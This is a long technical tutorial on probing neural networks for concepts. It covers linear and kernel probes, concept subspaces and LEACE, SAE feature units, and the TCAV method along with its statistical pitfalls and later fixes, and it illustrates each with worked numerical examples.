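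Features can score well above chance even in an untrained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features, with average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained language models and 0.76 to 0.84 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.65 would therefore not be evidence that a model had learned the feature.

If a probe scores about the same on a trained network as on an untrained one, that doesn't show that the trained network lacks the concept. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, yet only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had clearly changed the network in ways the probes couldn't detect. Similarly, in the ELMo results above, layer 2 barely beats the untrained network on accuracy (96.6% against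 96.3%) but has much higher selectivity, which suggests that the trained layer relies less on word identity. It makes sense to run both baselines because the untrained network shows what the probe can get from the input without training, and the control task shows what the probe can memorise.

### When no flat boundary works

A linear probe can also fail on a concept that the activations separate perfectly well. The square of four animals from earlier shows this with numbers. Put tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear classifier computes w₁a + w₂b + c from the two activations a and b, and answers "striped" if the result is positive. To get both striped animals right it needs

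w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0,

and adding these gives c > 0. To get both plain animals right it needs

w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so the best a linear probe can do is get three animals out of four right.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the requirement of a flat boundary with a weaker one, which they call concept smoothness. The activation space should divide into a region where the concept is mostly present, called the concept activation region, and a region where it is mostly absent. Two nearby points in a densely populated area should fall in the same region.

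To find it, they use a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. A common choice is κ(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²). The concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = average κ between h and the positives − average κ between h and the negatives.

A new animal at (1, 0.5) is close to the tigers. Its kernel values are 0.78 for tigers and 0.002 for zebras, an average of 0.39. For lions and cows they are 0.11 and 0.01, an average of 0.06. The density is the difference between these averages, 0.33, which is positive, so the animal counts as striped. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel. It runs faster because it needs only some of the examples to draw the boundary.

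"Concept Activation Regions" compares regions of activation space with directions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in late layers. The paper attributes this to late layers having fewer dimensions, which makes flat boundaries harder to find.

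They also compared each method's class scores with how often people had marked the concept in that class. Across the three datasets, the correlation was 0.86 to 1.00 for regions and 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV. This comparison favours regions, because only their score is meant to measure how often a concept is present. TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which don't have yellow wings. That might be a mistake or a real quirk of how the network computes its score for crows.

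A bigger worry is that a curved boundary is a more powerful probe. In the square, a kernel classifier finds "tigers and zebras" easily, but it would find "tigers and lions" or "tigers and cows" just as easily. Its success shows that the network separates the four species, but not that it represents stripes as a concept. This risk applies to Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments because they deliberately chose concepts that match the classes unambiguously. The right control would be to give each species a random label, and a concept's region should outperform that control before anyone treats the concept as one the network represents.

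Their medical example has a similar problem. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and could recover each patient's cancer grade from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the network discovered the grading system. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so the grade might have been just as easy to recover from an untrained network.

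If a linear probe fails, training a small nonlinear probe is a useful check on whether the linear boundary caused the failure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 on one target and a nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the linear boundary wasn't the cause of the low score. If both probes fail, that is still only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since it may be present at another layer or position.

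### Four measures of a concept subspace

Many concepts have more than two values and need more than one direction. A probe for 28 professions has 28 weight vectors, which together span a subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) evaluates such a subspace by training new probes on the part of the activations inside it and on the part outside it. The probes predict the concept and a second concept that the subspace is not supposed to represent.

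| Measure | What it is | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept, inside the subspace | Accuracy with all activations | Majority-class accuracy |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept, outside the subspace | Majority-class accuracy | Accuracy with all activations |
| Purity | Error for the second concept, inside the subspace | Majority-class error | Error with all activations |
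| Interference | Error for the second concept, outside the subspace | Error with all activations | Majority-class error |

High retention and low leakage mean the subspace contains the concept. High purity and low interference mean the subspace is disentangled from the second concept. None of these four metrics shows whether the network uses the subspace, because testing that requires an intervention.

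Naowarat and colleagues used separate parts of their data to find the subspace, train the new probes and test them. Of the five ways they compared of finding a subspace, an ordinary linear probe and LEACE show the contrast best. LEACE is a method for erasing concepts that finds the part of the activations whose removal leaves no linear relationship with the labels. They tested gender and profession in BERT, using short biographies, and speech sounds (phones) and speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. In the table, all numbers are percentages, and the second concept is the other one in the pair.

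| Concept | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Linear probe | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Best / worst case | 99.1 / 53.5 | 53.5 / 99.1 | 70.0 / 25.3 | 25.3 / 70.0 |
| Profession | Linear probe | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Best / worst case | 74.7 / 30.0 | 30.0 / 74.7 | 46.5 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 46.5 |
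| Phones | Linear probe | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | Best / worst case | 87.8 / 7.8 | 7.8 / 87.8 | 97.3 / 20.1 | 20.1 / 97.3 |
| Speakers | Linear probe | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | Best / worst case | 79.9 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 79.9 | 92.2 / 12.2 | 12.2 / 92.2 |

How disentangled two concepts appear depends on which one is removed. Removing LEACE's gender subspace hardly affects profession, but removing its profession subspace raises the error for gender from about 1% to 15%. The gender subspace is a single direction, so it can overlap little with other subspaces.

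Even a random subspace can have high retention. A random subspace of HuBERT's activations, with about as many dimensions as there are phones, still gave 57.9% accuracy for phones. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, a random subspace retained profession as well as the full activations did. A retention score therefore needs to be compared with that of a random subspace of the same size.

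Speaker identity is the clearest example here of a concept that needs many dimensions. The subspaces in the table were learned from 40 speakers and tested on 40 others. When learned from 1,172 speakers, a 40-dimensional LEACE subspace retained 60.9%, still well short of the 80% available.

Raising retention to 77.4% and reducing leakage to 6.9% took 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. At that size, purity had fallen from 89.0% to 30.2%, so the "speaker" subspace also held most of the information about phones. A vector for a particular person's voice may still be useful, but these results suggest that no small subspace represents speaker identity in general.

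### Two subspaces for the same concept

The most important result is in the rows for gender, where the linear probe and LEACE each found a single, different direction that retained gender perfectly. Removing the linear probe's direction still let a new probe predict gender with 98.7% accuracy, while removing LEACE's direction reduced accuracy to 58.6%, close to that of always guessing the majority class.

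This can happen whenever a network stores the same information more than once. Suppose a layer has two activations, and both are 1 for women and −1 for men. The direction (1, 0) uses only the first activation and classifies everyone correctly. If we remove it, the second activation still classifies everyone correctly, so retention and leakage are both 100%. The direction (1, 1) also classifies everyone correctly, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer either direction. But removing (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the two activations, which is zero for everyone, so leakage falls to chance.

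So there may be no single gender direction. A concept direction depends on the method and data used to find it, and a claim about its geometry, such as that it is perpendicular to the direction for profession, may be true of one method's direction but not another's. Naowarat and colleagues argue that researchers should draw conclusions from a subspace's structure only if it has both high retention and low leakage. That is a good rule for claims about where a concept is. High retention is enough for detecting a concept, but erasing it requires low leakage.

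Low leakage is hard to achieve. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept in the data used to fit it, but on new data a probe still identified phones with 29.6% accuracy, far above the 7.8% from always guessing the most common phone.

### Concepts as sets of SAE features

Separability needs a slightly different definition for sparse autoencoders, because each feature is either active or inactive on a given input. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask how well it matches the set of inputs that activate a feature. They also compare concepts with groups of features, called units, which count as active only if all their features are active.

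A unit detects a concept if it is active on every example of the concept, even if it is also active on other inputs. A unit that is always active therefore detects every concept. A unit separates a concept if it is also inactive on every input without the concept. Zhang and colleagues define a stricter standard, approximation, which also counts errors in parts of the activation space where there are no data. This standard matters for unfamiliar inputs, because a unit can separate the known examples and still be active across large parts of the space that contain no data.

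Whether separation is possible depends on the convex hull of the examples, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For standard SAE features, one feature can separate a concept only if the hull of the concept's examples and the hull of all other inputs don't meet. In the square of animals, the hull of tigers and zebras is a diagonal line, the hull of lions and cows is the other diagonal, and they cross at the centre, so one feature is not enough. Several features can succeed if no other input lies inside the concept's hull, and here two are enough:

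z₁ = max(0, 1 + a − b) and z₂ = max(0, 1 − a + b).

Both z₁ and z₂ equal 1 for tigers and zebras. For lions z₂ is 0, and for cows z₁ is 0, so only the striped animals activate both. Suppose the data also include horses at (0, 0), halfway between tigers and zebras. Then no group of such features can separate the striped animals, because any feature that is active on both tigers and zebras must also be active on everything between them, including horses.

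These theorems establish which units could exist, but not which ones training will produce. In an experiment with artificial data, the best single feature for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405, and a unit of seven features reached 0.887. (F1 combines the share of the concept's examples that activate the unit with the share of the unit's activations that occur on examples of the concept, and 1 is perfect.) On photographs of tench, a type of fish, five features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. A concept that needs several features isn't necessarily complicated, because the SAE may have learned badly placed features. For 12 of 15 concepts, the best result overall came from a single feature in another type of SAE, which keeps only the most active features for each input.

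Features in a language model matched human concepts poorly. Zhang and colleagues took 36 SAEs trained on the small model Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that represent the first letter of a word. For each letter, they chose the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "b near the start". A written rule for that feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The negative set should therefore include near misses, such as words with "b" as the second letter.

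## Measuring the model's sensitivity with gradients

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry a concept, but the network's output may not depend on that concept. The best-known test of that dependence is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues based on the zebra calculation described earlier.

### From a direction to a score

TCAV starts with the concept direction v from the zebra example, scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, a longer vector would give larger derivatives even if the model were no more sensitive to the concept.

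The next step calculates S_k(x), the directional derivative from the same example, for every input x of class k:

S_k(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [s_k(h(x) + εv) − s_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇s_k(h(x)) · v.

Here s_k is the logit, the number the network computes for the class before converting its scores to probabilities. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the derivative is positive.

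In an invented example, the stripe direction is again v = (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along v | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | (0.15, −0.1) | 0.01 | Yes |
| D | (−2, −1) | −2.00 | No |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that stripes usually favour "zebra". But the average derivative is −0.42, because the derivative for photograph D is large and negative. The TCAV score gives photograph C, whose derivative is close to zero, the same weight as D.

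Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivatives instead of counting their signs, but a share between 0 and 1 is easier to read. Another reason to count signs is that the scale of the derivatives isn't known in advance, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*, so 0.1 may be a lot in one layer and very little in another.

The last step is a significance test, which is needed because any set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with the same concept examples and a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, which they treat as neutral because positive and negative derivatives are then equally common. The test compares the average's distance from 0.5 with the spread of the scores.

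### When only a linear map follows the layer

Suppose that the only thing between the chosen layer and the class score is a linear map:

s_k(h) = w · h + b.

The gradient of this function is w for every input, so every photograph has the same derivative, w · v. The TCAV score is 1 if this derivative is positive and 0 if it is negative.

With w = (0.5, −0.25), the direction (0.469, 0.883) gives a derivative of 0.014 and a score of 1. Turning that direction by three degrees, to (0.423, 0.906), gives a derivative of −0.015 and a score of 0. A random direction also scores 0 or 1, since it is almost never perpendicular to w. So a score of 1 from one run isn't evidence that the concept matters, or even that the direction represents anything.

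This case isn't rare. GoogLeNet, one of the two image classifiers in the original TCAV experiments, ends by averaging its last activations across the image and applying a linear layer. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that scores move towards the extremes in layers closer to the output, and they attribute this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. Kim and colleagues interpreted scores in late layers as showing a more direct influence on the prediction, but some of the pattern may simply result from this near-linearity.

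The linear case also shows how much TCAV loses by discarding magnitude. A concept with a large effect and one with a tiny effect differ only in the size of w · v, so TCAV gives them the same score.

### What the significance test can rule out

Repeating the run and applying a t-test to the scores catches directions whose sign keeps flipping. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. But a concept can pass the test on weak evidence. If 290 of 500 runs score 1 and the other 210 score 0, the average is 0.58. Compared with 0.5, that gives a t-statistic of about 3.6, well above the usual threshold of about 2, so the concept passes even though 42% of the runs gave the opposite result.

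A more serious problem is that the concept examples stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" is a set of 50 random photographs. By chance, their average activation differs a little from the average of all photographs, and that difference stays the same in all 500 runs. Assume also that a linear map follows the layer, that the direction is a difference between two averages, and that each run draws 50 new random photographs for comparison. The fixed chance difference and the new noise in each run then have the same spread, so the share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test rejects 0.5 unless the share is within about 0.05 of 0.5, so a meaningless set of photographs would pass about nine times out of ten. Adding runs would raise that rate.

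Some implementations compare a concept's scores with those of random concepts instead of with 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues report that the official TCAV code does this, and so does *TCAV Image*, a tutorial from the software library Captum. This is an improvement when the scores of random directions don't average 0.5, but a t-test still only tests whether two averages differ. It is more useful to check whether a random set of pictures would often produce a score as extreme as the concept's.

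Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept examples, train a direction on the shuffled labels, and repeat this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled directions that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. They tried the t-test and the permutation test on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, such as textures and "great white shark". TCAV found a significant effect in 100% of cases with the t-test and 60% with the permutation test. When they also replaced the derivative with a larger step, the rate fell to 13%, or 0% after correcting for the number of tests.

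These figures depend on the assumption that textures are irrelevant to sharks. Stripes could easily lower a network's shark score, which would be a real effect. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for these pairs. Still, a test that gives a significant result for every concept isn't useful for choosing between them.

When a linear map follows the layer, the sign count is 0 or 1 for every concept direction and every shuffled direction. The permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 1 for every concept, including those that matter. The score has to use magnitude to distinguish the concepts that matter from the rest.

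### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each picture. Each network's training data had a different noise level, which set how often a random word replaced the correct one. At 0%, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab", and at 30%, nearly a third of the pictures had a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

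They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If the network still performed well, it must have been using the picture; if its performance fell, it had relied on the caption. For TCAV, they made one concept from each class's pictures and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and TCAV scored the picture concept high. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its TCAV score rose with the caption noise. This match is good evidence that TCAV can detect a large difference in what a network uses. However, the ground truth is only approximate, because a network that could classify equally well from the picture or the caption would do well without captions, even if captions strongly affected its output when present.

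Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most for one prediction. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw maps for only one network and completed six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale, and rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

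People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In more than half the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other kind did not.

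This is strong evidence against reading these saliency maps by eye, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores any better. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, later wrote that people almost always identified the right source when they had TCAV scores, but the original paper doesn't describe any participants who were given them. Its participants saw saliency maps, and the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves.

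### Grading diabetic eye disease

The medical example in the same paper is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable condition that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a doctor.

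For grade 4, the TCAV scores agreed with medical practice, as they were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. The scores for grade 1 sometimes disagreed with it. For example, a type of aneurysm that the paper labels HMA had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of grade 2. The network also often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor said she would like to reduce the importance of HMA in the network's predictions of grade 1.

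The score led to a useful conversation, but it doesn't explain the mistake. A high score for grade 1 means that more HMA tends to raise the grade 1 output. To explain why the network calls mild cases moderate, HMA would have to raise the grade 2 output by more, and checking that requires knowing the size of each effect. Making HMA raise the grade 1 output less, with no other change, might lead the network to call even more mild cases moderate.

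*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as still mainly a research tool for analyzing tissue images, and notes that its results depend heavily on the quality, number and diversity of the concept examples.

### What the derivative leaves out

TCAV counts the signs of gradients and ignores their size, so it can give a high score to a concept that makes no practical difference. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and in one version of the data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, which showed that the network had learned to ignore colour, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

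Goyal and colleagues attribute the problem to the correlation between colour and orientation, because it didn't occur when the colours were balanced. Schrouff and colleagues did find the problem with balanced colours. Their network identified orientation perfectly on test images, yet colour was significant in two of its three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but counting their signs ignores their size. Correlated training data may make the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it.

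The derivative can also be zero for a concept that matters to the network's output, because it only describes the network's behaviour close to the current input. Suppose the stripe value of a zebra photograph is 2.6, and the network adds the stripe value to the zebra score up to a maximum of 2. Slightly more or less striping doesn't change the score, so the derivative is zero. Removing the stripes would lower the score by 2, which could easily change the label. This is called saturation, and it tends to affect the inputs where the concept is most obvious.

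The result also depends on the layer. Each direction belongs to one layer, and Nicolson and colleagues found that directions for the same concept can have inconsistent effects in different layers. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, suggest using the latest layer from which the concept is still fully predictable, because earlier layers contain more information that is irrelevant to the task. This is reasonable if the method keeps the size of the derivative, but with TCAV's sign count it leads researchers to choose layers where scores of 0 and 1 are most common.

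Finally, the derivative may describe a change in activations that no real input produces. Adding stripes to a photograph changes its activations, but not necessarily in the direction v. Pfau and colleagues measured such changes by editing the texture or contrast of images. If a concept always moved activations in the same direction, a single vector would reproduce all the changes. By their measure, even the best single vector described texture changes poorly, with 24% to 44% accuracy depending on the layer. For contrast, accuracy ranged from 37% to 84%.

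### Replacing hard votes with soft ones

Several later methods change how TCAV combines the derivatives. One reason is that more data doesn't always make the score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the concept direction becomes more stable as the number of random examples grows, but they found that the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. They attribute this to inputs whose derivatives are close to zero and can change sign after a tiny change in the concept direction. They recommend dividing the random examples among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

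Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the reverse: use all the examples to train one direction, and replace each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. In one version of their method, each input contributes

Φ(S_k(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative, meaning how much it would vary with a different draw of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2 contributes Φ(0.5) = 0.69, where TCAV would count a full vote. If the errors are normally distributed, a flatter version of this curve has the same expected score as averaging many runs, with no larger variance. That makes it the better use of a fixed set of examples, as long as the researcher can estimate the standard errors well.

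The soft vote measures confidence that the effect is positive, not its size. With enough examples, the standard error is so small that even a tiny positive derivative contributes nearly 1. If the true derivative is exactly zero, the contribution in the formula above is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are. The method reduces the noise in TCAV's result, but judging how much a concept matters still requires the size of the derivative.

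### Using the size of the derivative

The simplest fix is to average the derivatives themselves. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, replaces TCAV's count with the raw derivative. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) also proposes a score that uses the derivative's magnitude, and extends the method to concepts that come in degrees, such as the area of cell nuclei. It finds a concept's direction by fitting a linear regression to the measurements instead of separating two groups.

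However, magnitude scores are less stable than sign scores. In Captum's tutorial, the stripes concept had a sign score of 1.0 for zebras in one GoogLeNet layer with either of two random sets, but its magnitude score was 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other.

Derivatives along unit-length concept directions also depend on the units in which a layer represents each concept. Bai and colleagues give an example with two activations, h₀ and h₁, an output y = 10h₀ + h₁, and two concepts with values c₀ = 100h₀ and c₁ = h₁. Raising c₀ by one unit raises the output by 0.1, while raising c₁ by one unit raises it by 1, so c₁ has ten times the effect. But the derivatives along the unit-length directions are 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which reverses the order.

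Their method, Concept Gradient, corrects this with the chain rule. If g is the function that computes the concept's value from the activations, the effect of the concept on the output is

(∇g · ∇s_k) / ‖∇g‖².

This measures the change in the output per unit of the concept, instead of per unit of distance in activation space. It also works for concepts that don't correspond to a single direction, because ∇g can differ from input to input. It requires training a model of the concept, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the original network. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of scaling rarely mattered much in practice, so the ability to handle concepts without a single direction is probably the greater benefit.

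### Taking a larger step

Other methods replace the infinitesimal change with a finite one. Pfau and colleagues add a fixed amount of the concept direction to the activations, run the rest of the network, and record the change in the predicted probability p_k:

change = p_k(h(x) + αv) − p_k(h(x)).

They used a step size of α = 10 and tested the method on images of lymph node tissue. They had raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. Given two images, their method correctly identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's derivative. On clothing images with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%.

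Pfau and colleagues conclude that the derivative is a poor approximation even for small changes, but their own results suggest a different explanation for most of the gap. A step of 0.1, a hundred times smaller, still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. The average change in probability was almost exactly proportional to the step size between 0.1 and 10, so the network behaved nearly linearly over that range, at least on average. Much of the improvement may come from measuring probabilities, since their version of TCAV used the cosine similarity between the gradient and the concept direction, which discards the gradient's size. The 45% also comes from TCAV's worst layer, and TCAV reached 68% to 70% in three others.

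Schrouff and colleagues deal with saturation by using integrated gradients, which add up the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. If it is instead the same activations with some of the concept direction removed, their score for an input simplifies to

s_k(h) − s_k(h − λv),

where λ sets how much to remove and s_k can be a probability or another class output. In the saturated zebra example, with λ = 2.6 this gives the full drop of 2 that the derivative missed. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) also uses integrated gradients in place of plain ones for this reason. The result depends on the choice of baseline, which has no single correct answer.

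For a classifier's "basketball" class, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, and also gave high scores to perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91). The integrated version of TCAV ranked the ball first and the hoop second, while its scores for gender and race were no different from those of directions trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

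The new scores also apply to single images. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants given no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those given only class-level concept scores were right 65% of the time. Adding scores for the individual picture raised accuracy to 82%. Many of the pictures were unusual, including a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so the task favoured information about individual images over facts about the class.

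## Checking that the direction stands for this concept alone

Reading a TCAV score as the effect of a concept assumes that the direction represents only that concept. A direction can violate this assumption and still classify every test example correctly.

### A grass direction that contains stripes

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. a₁ is 1 for pictures with stripes and 0 for the rest, and a₂ is 1 for pictures with grass and 0 for the rest. The zebra score is 2a₁, so grass doesn't affect it. Half of the pictures contain stripes. Zebras live in grassland, so grass appears in 90% of the striped pictures and only 10% of the others.

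To test grass, a researcher subtracts the average activation of pictures without grass from the average activation of pictures with it. Of the pictures with grass, 90% also have stripes, so their activations average (0.9, 1). The pictures without grass average (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.8, 1), or about (0.62, 0.78) after scaling to length 1. The gradient of the zebra score is (2, 0) for every picture, so the derivative along this "grass" direction is always about 1.25 and the TCAV score is 1.

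The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. Random pictures average (0.5, 0.5), so using them as negatives gives the same direction, and so does repeating the run with new random pictures. High accuracy doesn't rule it out either. Along (0.8, 1), every picture with grass scores at least 1 and every picture without it scores at most 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 classifies them all correctly.

If the researcher chooses examples in which grass and stripes are uncorrelated, the difference of averages becomes (0, 1) and the derivative is correctly 0. A maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, also gives (0, 1) here, even with the correlated pictures.

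### What the choice of classifier can and can't fix

The maximum-margin classifier finds a direction for the concept alone only because some pictures near the boundary break the correlation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that without such pictures the classifier will also use the correlated property, even if the concept's own activations separate the examples perfectly.

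For example, suppose a₂ ranges from −2 (clearly no grass) to 2 (a meadow). The borderline pictures are a striped animal on sparse grass at (1, 0.5) and a plain animal on greenish soil at (0, −0.5). The exceptions to the correlation are clear-cut: a plain animal in a meadow at (0, 2) and a striped one indoors at (1, −2). The direction (0, 1) separates grass from no grass with a gap of 1 between the nearest pictures. The gap along (0.71, 0.71) is wider, at 1.41, so the classifier picks that direction. The derivative along it is 1.41, although the network's output still doesn't depend on grass. Collecting more exceptions won't help unless some of them are borderline.

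Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing the probe's accuracy on the exceptions with that of a clean probe, trained on examples without the correlation:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on exceptions) / (clean probe's accuracy on exceptions)|.

A high value is a clear warning, but a faulty direction can still have a value of zero, as in both grass examples, where it classifies every exception correctly.

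A classifier can also give the wrong direction when the difference of averages gives the right one. Suppose a₁ is the amount of striping plus brightness, a₂ is brightness alone, and brightness is unrelated to striping. Adding stripes changes only a₁, and the difference of averages correctly gives (1, 0). A classifier can separate striped pictures from others more accurately by subtracting the brightness, so its direction is (1, −1). If the output depends only on a₂ and increases with it, the derivative along the classifier's direction is negative even though adding stripes has no effect.

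In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this with concepts they could add to or remove from images, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, so they knew the true direction. At every layer of the network VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated the examples better. They also generated pictures of birds in which one body part defined each species, so the TCAV score for that part should differ from 0.5. In two of three networks, the difference of averages gave scores of exactly 0 or 1, while the classifiers' scores were closer to 0.5. In the third, every method did equally well.

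Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present and the difference of averages for measuring its effect. This is sensible, but the difference of averages is only trustworthy if the examples are balanced, as the grass example shows. In one common case, a timestamp appears mostly on pictures of one disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) handles this by taking all the examples, with and without the timestamp, from the same class, so that the direction doesn't also represent the disease.

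### How much probes rely on surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for this problem in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained a probe on 50 pictures with it and 50 without. They then collected pictures that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object and trained a second probe to recognise those. The second probe had never been given a picture of the object, but it detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

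Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object. But some of the similarity between the two probes comes from the procedure itself. The second probe's positive examples all scored high along the first probe's direction, so the second probe would partly recover that direction even if the first had learned the object well. A horse probe, for example, might mistake cows for horses because the animals look alike.

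Pictures of what the probes respond to are more direct evidence. The car probe responded more to scenes with roads and buildings, and the building probe relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because it was detecting sky. A probe trained to match the object's outline responded more to shiny car parts and less to roads.

### The same concept in different layers

Nicolson and colleagues studied how concept directions differ between layers, mix with other concepts and depend on position. Besides photographs, they used Elements, a dataset of generated images that each contain four shapes of varying colour and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which properties define each class.

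They call two directions consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the network. If f computes the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's, this means that

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every input,

where v₁ is the direction in the earlier layer and v₂ the direction in the later one. They proved that this is possible only if f is a linear map plus a function that repeats itself with every step of v₁. Ordinary layers don't behave like that. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, for instance, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. No single v₂ can match both.

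This condition is much stricter than TCAV requires, since two directions can affect the network differently and still give similar scores. The scores did sometimes conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet50 trained on photographs, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no clear influence in earlier ones. Part of that change may occur because TCAV scores tend to become extreme near the output.

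To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

agreement = |2 × (share of layers with a score above that of random directions) − 1|.

The agreement is 0.5 if six of eight layers are above, and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for photographs. But it was 0.5 or less for 23% of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in photographs, so relying on a single layer is risky.

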